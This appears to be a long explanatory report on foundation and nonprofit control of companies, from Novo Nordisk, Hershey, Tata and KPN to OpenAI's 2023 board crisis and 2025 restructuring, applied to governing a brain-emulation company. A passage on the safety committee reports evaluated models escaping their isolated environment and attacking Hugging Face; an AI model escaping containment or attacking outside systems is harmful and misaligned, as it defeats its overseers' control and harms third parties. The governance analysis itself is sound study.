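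The board gave way, citing the foundation's majority of the votes as a reason for calling a special shareholders' meeting (statement reproduced in Pharmaceutical Executive, 2025). The chair and six other directors stepped down at that meeting on 14 November, 24 days after the dispute became public (Novo Nordisk, 2025). Shareholders elected four replacements. By contrast, the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, who had a contract but no votes, have spent years in court.

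The new chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, had run the company from 2000 to 2016 and remained chair of the foundation as well. Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance* says that only two of the five shareholder-elected directors then counted as independent. Shareholders re-elected Sørensen in March 2026 and added three directors (Novo Nordisk, 2026). He plans to stay for two or three years, and BioSpace reports that he told investors the foundation did not want this kind of governance in future. Majken Schultz, who chairs the Carlsberg Foundation, said in *Carlsberg-ejers forperson om Rebiens træk* (Kongskov, 2026) that she would never do the same. Kasper Meisner Nielsen, a Copenhagen professor, warned in the same article that the affair could deter international investors from companies that Danish foundations own.

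The case answers the doubt that nonprofit parents are too passive to use their votes. It also shows how quickly the separation between owner and company can disappear. If the chair of an emulation company's parent also took over the company's board, the person responsible for noticing misuse of the emulations would be supervising their use. A charter could allow this in an emergency but require the chair to give up their seat at the parent, or at least their vote there on the company's affairs, until the emergency ended.

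The foundation can choose Novo Nordisk's directors alone, but it would normally need other investors' support to change the articles of association, the Danish equivalent of a charter. A change requires two-thirds of the votes cast and two-thirds of the capital represented at the meeting, and the foundation holds little more than a quarter of the company's capital. The other investors cannot change the articles without the foundation either.

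### Hershey and the attorney general

In July 2002 the trustees of the Milton Hershey School Trust announced that they wanted to sell its controlling stake in the chocolate maker Hershey because they had a duty to diversify the trust's investments, as Education Week (2002) reported. The charitable trust, which supports a school for needy children in Pennsylvania, owned about a third of Hershey's shares and held about three-quarters of the votes. Alumni, local residents and the state's attorney general, Mike Fisher, objected to the plan almost at once.

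Fisher, who was running for governor, argued that a sale would harm the local community (Klick and Sitkoff 2008, *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*). On 4 September a judge granted his request for an injunction, which barred the trustees from any agreement that "would or could commit" them to a sale (quoted in the appeal ruling, *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust*). The trustees appealed but abandoned the sale that month. The judge later lifted the injunction as moot and ordered the trust to give the attorney general prompt written notice of any future plan to sell, PLANSPONSOR reported.

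Klick and Sitkoff estimated that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth, after allowing for movements in the wider market. Hershey's shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30 on news of the sale and fell to $65.00 when the trustees dropped it. According to Harvard Law School, about $850 million of the loss fell on the trust, and so on the children whom the attorney general is supposed to protect. Hansmann and Thomsen object that this is one event at one company, and that Hershey's shares beat both its industry and the Dow Jones index over the surrounding four years.

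The estimate is weaker evidence against nonprofit control of an emulation project than it seems. A share price jumps when control comes up for sale because buyers pay extra for control. By the same method, a parent that turned down $3 billion for the $1 billion emulation company would be counted as destroying $2 billion, even though the parent was set up to turn down such offers.

The founders should worry that Fisher defended the town when the trust existed for the school. An attorney general in a state with an emulation data centre might likewise fight hard to keep the jobs there and take little interest in how the company treated its emulations. Nobody else could easily step in. When the school's alumni association tried to sue over the trust's administration, a lower court allowed it, but Pennsylvania's Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that the association had no right to. The trust's board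 was also unstable. In 2016 it rejected a $23 billion offer from the food company Mondelez and, after months of infighting, agreed in principle to reforms that the attorney general's office wanted, as Fortune (2016) reported.

### The Tata trustees fall out

The Tata Trusts, a group of Indian charities, own about two-thirds of Tata Sons, the holding company for businesses that make steel, cars and software. Ratan Tata, who had led the trusts for decades, died in October 2024, and his half-brother Noel Tata succeeded him as chair. In September 2025 the trustees split over who should represent them on the board of Tata Sons. One group refused to renew the seat of Vijay Singh, a former head of India's defence ministry, and put forward Mehli Mistry, but the other group blocked him.

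In October Noel Tata and other senior figures met India's home and finance ministers in Delhi. Indian newspapers reported that the ministers urged them to restore stability. Later that month Noel Tata and two other trustees ended Mistry's own trusteeship by voting against renewing his term.

The Indian government owned no stake in Tata Sons that entitled it to settle the quarrel, but it had an interest because the group is so large, and the quarrel gave it an opening to intervene. A divided parent of an emulation company would likewise give each faction a reason to seek a minister's support, and the minister might want computing time in return. Founders can reduce the risk by writing down in advance how the parent breaks a deadlock, for example by letting a retired judge decide only the disputed appointment. A permanent tie-breaker would have more power and could use it as Giant Food's lawyer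 did.

### KPN's emergency foundation

Many Dutch companies guard against hostile takeovers with a foundation that normally owns no shares. The company gives the foundation an option to buy new preference shares, which carry votes and a fixed dividend. If a hostile buyer appears, the foundation uses the option and gets up to half of the votes. It needs little money to do this because it pays only a quarter of the shares' face value at first.

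KPN, the former state telephone company of the Netherlands, had such a foundation in August 2013, when the Mexican group América Móvil announced a bid of €2.40 a share. América Móvil already owned almost 30% of KPN. On 29 August the foundation exercised its option on preference shares and took nearly half of the votes, which cut América Móvil's voting share to about 15%. The foundation said América Móvil had not agreed terms to protect KPN's employees, customers and other interests. América Móvil withdrew in October after talks failed, and KPN cancelled the preference shares early the next year.

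An emulation company that had sold voting shares to the public could use the same device, but it would protect the company only against someone buying votes. A lender invited in by the directors, as at MPower, would not trigger it unless the foundation was willing to oppose the people who had granted its option. A ministry that became the company's main customer would not trigger it either. Executives might also use the defence to protect themselves. Hansmann and Thomsen mention the Netherlands as the most conspicuous place where foundations have helped managers entrench their own control.

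### From breweries to brain emulation

Breweries and drug companies pay for their own growth, which may be the main reason their foundations have kept control. Thomsen and colleagues caution that foundation ownership suits companies with enough capital and cash flow to finance much of their expansion. An emulation project would have neither for years. Its parent would start out holding votes in a company that needed outside funding, whereas the Carlsberg Foundation has had a working brewery since 1882.

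The lack of revenue would also leave the parent poorly informed. Novo Nordisk's foundation could see a falling share price and a competitor's sales, and it acted on them. An emulation company in its tenth year of scanning would have no sales to compare, so its parent would depend on what the executives chose to report. Once the company earned money, its accounts might mislead the parent further, because renting a thousand copies of an engineer to one army would show up as strong profits. A parent that spent its dividends on good causes would also have a motive to approve such a deal. The parent would need its own technical staff with access to the machines, and an endowment that did not depend on the company's profits.

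The foundations' long horizon suits an emulation project better, within limits. Danish foundations rarely sell their companies and keep debts low. But large foundation-owned firms scored slightly lower than other large firms on an index of long-term investment, so their patience may not extend to spending on distant projects. The survival figures also measure only whether a company still exists, so an emulation company that a government had quietly turned into a military contractor would count as a success.

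Novo Nordisk's directors had little leverage when the foundation told them to leave, because the company's factories, patents and roughly 78,500 employees would not leave with them. But if an emulation company's parent dismissed a popular chief executive, a rival could, within a week, hire most of the few people who knew how to run the system. The threat of a similar staff departure helped defeat OpenAI's nonprofit board in 2023.

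## Why did OpenAI's nonprofit board fail to remove its chief executive in 2023?

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the charity that controls the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later Altman had the job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving. The directors gave way, although no shareholder had outvoted them and no court had intervened, because almost the entire staff had threatened to move to Microsoft, which would have left the board in control of very little.

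### The charity, the company and Microsoft

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory funded by donations. It needed more computing than donors would pay for, so in 2019 the charity created a for-profit subsidiary that could raise money from investors. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes the resulting structure, in which the charity's board oversaw the whole group. Investors agreed to cap their profits at up to 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI advised them to view any investment "in the spirit of a donation". No outsider could vote the directors out, and under Delaware law usually only a fellow director or the state attorney general could sue them.

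Microsoft had committed $13 billion by 2023 but had no vote on the board. Its influence came from contracts. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026), these gave it an exclusive licence to sell products based on OpenAI's technology, the right to place 20 Microsoft employees inside OpenAI, and a say in "major decisions" that affected those products. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power. Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to its servers.

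The board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The three outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research centre. Several other directors had recently left, and those who remained could not agree on replacements. According to *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026), Toner later testified that Altman contributed to the deadlock over adding an AI safety expert and generally proposed people from commercial start-ups.

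The departures made it possible to dismiss Altman, which took four votes on the six-member board. Sutskever had considered replacing him for at least a year, but he said in an October 2025 deposition (sworn pretrial testimony) that he had thought it unfeasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

### From the dismissal to the return

The three independent directors had asked Sutskever for evidence. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most or all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo using a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to make the discussions "disappear".

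On Thursday 16 November the four directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive, and they announced it on Friday. They wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board in its responsibilities, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*. They gave no examples. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company that day. By evening three more people had reportedly left, including the director of research, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023). Microsoft said publicly that it remained committed to Murati and her team.

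By Saturday Microsoft's lawyers were drawing up papers for a new company that could employ the people leaving OpenAI. That weekend OpenAI's directors held a call with the leaders of Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, about merging the two companies. The talks ended almost at once. Sutskever recalled that the other directors were much more supportive of a merger than he was, but Toner has publicly called that false, according to the Marketing AI Institute.

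On Sunday the board announced that it stood by its decision. Murati had sided with Altman by then, and the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages between that evening and Monday morning. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that Altman asked her whether things were going well or badly, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad."

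On Monday 20 November, employees published a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to a new Microsoft subsidiary, which had offered them all jobs. More than 750 of the roughly 770 staff eventually signed it. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever signed too, three days after helping to dismiss Altman. Shear, whom the board had just hired, threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

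The two sides settled late on Tuesday, and by Wednesday 22 November Altman was chief executive again. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their board seats. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman and Brockman did not get their seats back at first, and the new directors ordered an outside investigation.

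### What each side stood to lose

The board had the legal right to fire its chief executive. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified as a paid expert for OpenAI's opponents in a later lawsuit, said that a nonprofit board may properly fire a chief executive who is not advancing the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). But the directors controlled a company whose value depended on its employees' knowledge, Microsoft's computers and investors' willingness to buy its shares. Employees, Microsoft and investors could each withdraw what they supplied without needing a vote.

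The employees had a large sum at stake that week because the investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to buy shares from them. The sale closed in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before, so an employee with shares worth $290,000 at the old price could expect about $800,000. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* recounts that after the dismissal, outside investors were pulling out of such purchases and considering whether to value the shares at zero. An employee who stayed while everyone else left would have held shares in an empty company. Signing the letter carried little risk because Microsoft had promised a job to anyone who left, so employees had good reason to sign whatever they thought of Altman.

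Microsoft's offer would have been expensive to carry out. During the talks, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, estimated that paying employees for their shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's. Microsoft also had its original investment to protect. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board set a target return of $92 billion. Reinstating Altman would cost Microsoft nothing extra, so it had good reason to prefer that outcome. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, denied demanding the reinstatement and said he was trying to stabilise OpenAI, according to *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026).

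The directors' only comparable threat was to let OpenAI collapse. Sutskever testified that when executives told the board that losing Altman would destroy the company, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission, Toner replied that it would be consistent. OpenAI's stated mission is to make sure that advanced AI benefits humanity, so if a company is building something dangerous, closing it might serve that mission better than running it.

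Microsoft's offer took that option away. OpenAI's employees would have continued their work under Altman, in a company that answered to Microsoft's shareholders. Microsoft already had a licence to the technology, and Nadella testified that if OpenAI imploded, "It all just doesn't disappear" (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*). The charity would have kept its mission but lost nearly all its influence over the work. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus for us" and made the employees' threat to leave much more credible.

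Once the directors believed the threat, they could bargain for at most some influence over who replaced them. Microsoft influenced that choice too. Nadella acknowledged messages in which he rejected some proposed directors and approved others, mostly general business leaders. Taylor responds that the outgoing board technically made the appointments. Both accounts can be true, in which case Microsoft, an investor without a vote, helped choose the directors of the charity that controlled its investment.

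### Why the staff sided with Altman

Much of the inside evidence comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor who later started a competing AI company, claimed that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. The court released thousands of pages of evidence before the trial. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury found for OpenAI in May 2026. The verdict did not settle whether the board was right to dismiss Altman. Witnesses described their own conduct two or more years after the events, sometimes with billions of dollars at stake.

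There is strong evidence that the board handled the dismissal badly, some of it from the directors themselves. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Field and Lopatto, 2026) summarises Toner's testimony that neither Altman nor Brockman had a chance to give his side, that the board did not pull their personnel files, and that it asked no investors or customers for their views. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and the board inexperienced. He had not checked Murati's allegations with the other people his memo named because, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He had expected the employees not to "feel strongly either way". Nadella said that he could not get clear reasons from the directors.

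The directors kept their plan secret because they believed Altman would block the dismissal if he heard about it, and how quickly he gathered support that weekend suggests they were right. But they could have kept the secret until Friday and then explained their reasons. McCauley later agreed that six incidents had contributed to the decision. One was Altman's alleged claim that OpenAI's safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, and another was his failure to tell the directors about ChatGPT before its release. Toner testified that they learned of the launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. A list like that might have persuaded some employees. The phrase "not consistently candid" gave them no specific reason to accept losing their chief executive and possibly their savings.

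Money gave employees a motive, but it does not explain everyone's behaviour. Sutskever held about $4 billion of vested shares, probably more than any other individual, and still voted for the dismissal. He testified that he was not worried about losing them and that he changed sides because he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed". A director who cared only about the research, or only about the shares, might have changed sides for the same reason.

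Employees' loyalty to Altman is hard to judge from the letter. Hundreds posted hearts online in support of his return, and many wrote that "OpenAI is nothing without its people". Yet Murati, the first to sign, had supplied much of the case against him. The Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported her testimony that he was "creating chaos" and sometimes deceived her and others. Employees had also heard only one side in any detail. McCauley testified that directors received reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

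The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated the dismissal for OpenAI's new directors, attributed it to a breakdown of trust. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the directors had hurried, had not warned important partners and had not let Altman respond.

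The findings on procedure match the later testimony. The summary's finding that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety is less convincing. Three of McCauley's six incidents involved safety reviews that Altman had allegedly skipped or misdescribed, so the directors' distrust of him was partly about safety. The investigators also reported to directors appointed under the settlement. McCauley doubted that Taylor could be impartial about Altman, who had proposed him for the board before the crisis. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to question Taylor's independence.

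### Amoral drift

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* offers a more general explanation. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the way listed companies shed their social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a company because the bidder plans to make it pollute more. Each small shareholder knows that their own decision will not change the outcome, so even those who dislike pollution sell. The managers expect this, so they increase pollution themselves to keep the share price up and deter the bidder.

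OpenAI had guarded against shareholders of that kind but, the chapter argues, not against "superstakeholders". The chapter uses this term for employees and suppliers who hold a large stake in future profits and also provide something the company cannot do without. An ordinary investor who dislikes a decision can sell or complain, but OpenAI's engineers and its computing supplier could shut the company down.

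The chapter says it "can only speculate" about what happened that week, and later testimony only partly supports its explanation. The explanation fits the years before the crisis fairly well. Rosie Campbell, a former employee, testified that OpenAI shifted its focus from research toward commercial products while she was there. In 2022 Murati complained in writing that OpenAI's most-cited goal was $100 million in revenue. Musk's lawyers say Microsoft had made that figure a condition of its next $10 billion investment.

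It is harder to tell from the week's events why employees signed the letter. Nearly all of them would have signed if their motive was money, but they might also have signed because they thought the board had treated Altman unfairly, which is roughly what they wrote. The best evidence for the second explanation is that even Shear, who had just accepted the job from the directors, would not stay without seeing their reasons.

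The board had the right to dismiss the chief executive but used it clumsily, and a patient board with a documented case might have succeeded. Some of its mistakes, however, followed from the nonprofit structure. McCauley testified that the arrangement relied on OpenAI's leaders to keep the board informed. Directors who depended on the chief executive for information had few ways to investigate him without his knowledge, so they used a colleague's screenshots.

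Better procedure would probably have kept some employees from signing the letter threatening to leave. It would not have changed Microsoft's licence, the pending share sale or the standing offer of jobs. A determined majority of the staff could therefore still have forced the board to choose between reinstating Altman and losing most of the company's employees.

Fried and Reiter (2026), two Harvard legal scholars, blame the structure for almost the opposite reason. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, they object that OpenAI and Anthropic let self-appointed guardians decide how much profit investors must give up. According to their abstract, reproduced on LexBlog, only Ben & Jerry's had tried this before, and its guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. Founders who want to protect a brain emulation project from its investors will not mind the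 harm to investors much. The risk that guardians defeat their own mission deserves more attention, since no one could vote out OpenAI's directors however badly they judged the situation.

The employees' threat to leave was in practice the only quick check on the board. The founders of an emulation company would want a similar check if its directors decided to rent a thousand copies of an engineer to an army. Employees could stop the directors by quitting, though emulations running on the company's own machines could not quit with them. A charter should therefore leave employees free to resign, ensure that they hear the board's evidence before they decide, and keep their savings from depending on which side wins.

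### What an emulation company's board would need

The parent of an emulation company should have its own lawyers and investigators as well as technical staff, all paid from its endowment. OpenAI's directors could have used such people to check from the records whether the safety board had approved a product. Sutskever said the episode taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Investigators who routinely interviewed employees could gather such knowledge without alerting a chief executive that a dismissal was near. They could also prepare a written explanation of the dismissal for staff to read the day it happened.

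A board that removes a chief executive needs a successor who is ready to take over and willing to defend the decision. According to Toner, Murati would serve as interim chief executive only if the board could legitimise its decision, yet she would not tell her own team that her complaints had contributed to it. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner said, "and she didn't realize that she was the wind." The parent could name a deputy every year and have that person agree in writing to take over at an hour's notice. The deputy should preferably not be the main witness against the chief executive. In an emulation company, the deputy would also need to take control of the operating passwords immediately.

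Computing contracts should stay in force if the board dismisses the chief executive. A supplier could promise to keep the machines running for two years whoever is in charge, and give up any right to cancel when the chief executive changes. It could also agree not to make a collective job offer to the staff during a dispute, although lawyers would have to draft that clause narrowly because competition law restricts agreements between employers about hiring. Technology licences matter at least as much. Microsoft could credibly offer to continue OpenAI's work because it already had rights to the technology. An emulation company that rented 20,000 chips from a supplier should never also license its brain scans to that supplier, which would then need only the staff to continue the work without the charity.

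Employees' pay should not depend on whether the chief executive stays. A company that lets staff sell shares could fix the dates in advance and find buyers who cannot withdraw because the chief executive has changed. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests also giving employees more shares if the company meets safety goals over a period such as three years. It notes that whoever measures safety would then control everyone's pay, and that three years is too short for dangers that may be decades away. Paying more in cash and less in shares would avoid both problems, but an emulation company, like most start-ups, would have little cash to spare.

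## What control does OpenAI's nonprofit hold since the 2025 restructuring?

In December 2024, a year after its board failed to remove Sam Altman, OpenAI proposed to end its charity's control of the company. A new public benefit corporation would have run the business, while the charity hired staff to fund health care, education and science. The charity would have held some shares, with no more power than any other minority shareholder. Two state attorneys general resisted the plan. Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, chooses every director of the company and can stop the release of a dangerous model. It is less clear whether the Foundation would use these powers against the company, because almost all its directors also sit on the company's board.

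### How the charity kept control

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024, when news of OpenAI's restructuring plan emerged. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also had a say because OpenAI holds charitable assets in his state.

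In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect those assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accuses the petitioners of "serious misconceptions". A campaign coalition, Not For Private Gain, set out the legal case against the plan in *An Open Letter*. The letter points out that OpenAI's founding documents commit it to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) benefits all of humanity, and argues that building AGI is different from that mission. If the charity exists to make sure the technology goes well, a large sum of money is a poor substitute for control over the company developing it.

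OpenAI conceded in May 2025 that the charity would stay in control. Jennings's office attributes this to its own "engagement and prompting" and that of Bonta. She then hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the new terms, and on 28 October she announced that she would not object. Bonta's office had signed a separate memorandum with OpenAI the day before.

### Shares and votes

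The Foundation received about 26% of the company's common equity, worth roughly $130 billion at the time, and a warrant for more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The stake is about the same size as the Novo Nordisk Foundation's in Novo Nordisk, but the OpenAI Foundation's control comes from a separate class of stock, Class N, which gives it the sole right to appoint directors. American tax law would normally stop a private foundation from owning this much voting stock. Aprill, in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, concludes that the OpenAI Foundation still qualifies as a public charity.

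The Foundation's power to remove directors is weaker than its power to appoint them. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) reports that shareholders can also dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, although the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every common share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a dismissal, holders of about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it. If new share sales cut the Foundation's stake to 20%, that figure would fall to 83%. The Foundation would still choose the replacement, so investors could remove a director for putting the mission first but could not install one of their own.

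In return, the charity lost its right to all profits above the investors' caps. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* calls the outcome a relative win on governance but an "enormous loss" on those caps. OpenAI had also reserved AGI for the charity to govern and excluded it from Microsoft's licence, but neither reservation remains. An emulation company could usefully exclude human emulations from its supplier's licence, because the supplier would then have less to offer staff who threatened to leave. But OpenAI bargained away its exclusion within six years, so the founders should require an outside enforcer's consent before anyone can drop theirs.

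### What the agreements require

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) has 28 numbered clauses, and Delaware's statement covers many of the same points. Clause 1 requires both the Foundation and the company to keep their headquarters in California, and the preamble discusses jobs and tax revenue at length. Pennsylvania's attorney general showed a similar concern for the local economy when he blocked the sale of Hershey.

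Clause 2 confirms the Foundation's powers to appoint and remove directors for as long as it holds Class N stock, and clause 3 gives the company the same mission as the Foundation. Under clause 7, the company needs the Foundation's written approval before:

- changing its governance guidelines;
- changing its stated mission;
- selling itself or material assets;
- issuing more Class N stock;
- creating other shares that vote in director elections, with an exception for some Class B stock;
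- amending its charter or bylaws in a way that does disproportionate harm to the Class N holder.

The last item covers changes made "by way of merger or otherwise", wording much like the phrase that preserved the shareholders' vote in *Elliott Associates v. Avatex*. Licences are not on the list, so an emulation company would have to add them.

Under clause 8, the company's directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety and security questions. On everything else, including lobbying, they still have the ordinary duty to balance the mission against other interests. Not For Private Gain criticizes this limit on the clause.

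Clauses 9 to 11 protect the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Foundation's board. The committee has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety, and it can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings and receives the directors' papers. The exact extent of the committee's powers is unclear because OpenAI has published neither the 2024 board resolution that defines them nor the contract.

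Clause 13 could be the most useful clause to a board that wanted to investigate. It requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, technology and other support the Foundation reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The directors who dismissed Altman had no such right on record.

Three clauses address the overlap between the boards, but only mildly. Clause 14 requires that within a year one director besides Kolter serve only on the Foundation's board. Clause 15 requires a majority of independent directors on the company's board but lets that board decide who is independent. Clause 21 requires people who sit on both boards to take annual training in their separate duties, some of it given by the company's own chief compliance officer.

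The memorandum's other important terms give the attorney general information and time. The company must publish a report on its mission every year, and its senior staff must be available to meet his office every quarter. The Foundation must give him 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or a move out of California. He can hire experts to review the proposal at the Foundation's expense. He cannot veto the proposal, so he would have to persuade a court to stop it. A San Francisco court hears disputes, and the memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing.

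### The safety committee's first year

The committee has used its authority at least twice. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes Kolter's May 2026 testimony that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and that its requests for information had held up other models. He said nobody had pushed back. OpenAI has not explained which models the committee delayed or why, and there is no public record of the committee refusing a release outright, which would be much harder for a company to accept than a delay.

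A more serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was evaluating had escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Around 700 AI agents took part, and OpenAI took a week to realise they were its own. Its staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation in late June but advised that stopping it "was not required". OpenAI has assigned the committee to oversee the investigation, but has not disclosed whether the committee knew of the earlier warnings.

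A power to halt releases would not have prevented the attack, because the company had not released the models. The committee's authority also covers development, but it can only intervene in problems it hears about. This gap would be wider at an emulation company, which might never release anything. It could run a thousand copies of an engineer on its own machines for a customer. A safety committee there would need to approve what the company runs and see the operating logs without having to ask the executives.

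Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the restructuring and works from public information, rates three commitments as potentially breached: the mission-only rule on safety, the supply of resources to the Foundation, and the independence of the company's board. The Hugging Face attack does not prove that any director put profit ahead of safety, but the coalition's evidence on resources is stronger. It found no sign that the Foundation has any staff assigned to oversee the company, although clause 13 entitles the Foundation to such staff free of charge. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Under OpenAI's internal rules, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release (Stokel-Walker 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The committee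 can then intervene.

The OpenAI Foundation strengthened the committee in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human interests from 2017 to 2021. He also became a Foundation director, but only a non-voting observer on the company's board. This gave the Foundation a second director who sits only on its own board, several weeks before the deadline. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. By November he was saying that AI labs should stop some of their work on algorithms "right now", and he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Christiano is not deferential, but he and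 Kolter have no votes on the company's board, and colleagues with seats on both boards can outvote them at the Foundation.

### What *Musk v. Altman* left undecided

Elon Musk's lawsuit could have established whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. He wanted the court to remove Altman and Greg Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company. OpenAI and Microsoft might also have had to pay the Foundation up to $150 billion, according to Michigan Public (2026). OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy replied that Musk had donated without conditions and so had no "charitable trust to enforce".

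The jury never reached that argument. Fortune (2026) reported that on 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the jurors deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The judge agreed and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal, according to The Decoder (2026).

Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or at least that he was unaware of it, until Microsoft's investment in 2023. OpenAI pointed out that it had created the for-profit company in 2019, according to the Daily Journal. When an organisation drifts from its purpose in small steps, an enforcer may look premature if it sues at the first step, but may be too late if it waits for an obvious breach. An emulation company's charter could require the directors to certify every year that they had complied with each duty it sets. A false certificate would probably give the enforcer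 a new breach to sue over, regardless of when the drift began.

### Preparing to list the shares

In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidential papers for a stock market listing, when it was valued at $852 billion (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). In November, Brockman said the company expected to be ready to list in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). OpenAI has cut its current fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion because investors showed less interest than it had expected (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*).

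When investors are hard to find, they can ask for concessions, and the Foundation's special rights would be an obvious target. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contract will survive the listing. It also asks whether the Foundation would have to supply the shares if OpenAI gave the US government a stake. The company cannot remove the Class N powers without the Foundation's approval, so the outcome depends on whether the Foundation's directors are willing to refuse.

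A stock market listing would make it easier for shareholders to sue over the balancing duty. They must now hold 2% of the company, worth about $17 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, but in a listed company $2 million of shares is enough. The lower threshold would help shareholders who care about the mission, but also those who think the directors give it too much weight.

### Would the directors use their powers?

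Optimists think the attorneys general turned a promise into terms they can enforce. Before 2025 they would have had to show that the charity's directors had neglected a broad duty to humanity, but now they can point to a missing report, a late notice or an empty seat. Despite its criticism, Not For Private Gain says the agreements may lead to more oversight in practice, although the Foundation controls less of the business than it did. Christiano's appointment supports this view, since OpenAI met the deadline for it.

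Pessimists about the nonprofit's control focus on the people who exercise it. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* observed in 2025 that the two boards were virtually identical and that the Foundation's directors largely deferred to Altman. Most of them also sat on the company's board, so they could not replace that whole board without removing themselves. Ellen Aprill, the tax scholar who studied the Foundation's status, told Stokel-Walker that for directors in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The Danish evidence supports the pessimists' concern, because companies that shared more than two board members with their foundations earned lower returns.

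The Foundation also has a financial reason not to halt a model. Its warrant rewards fast growth, and by September 2026 its stake was worth nearly $200 billion. If a halt took 5% off the company's value, the Foundation would lose about $10 billion on paper. It planned to spend at least $1 billion in a year, so the loss would equal ten years of spending at that rate. But it would still have about $190 billion, so a board that took the mission seriously could easily afford the loss.

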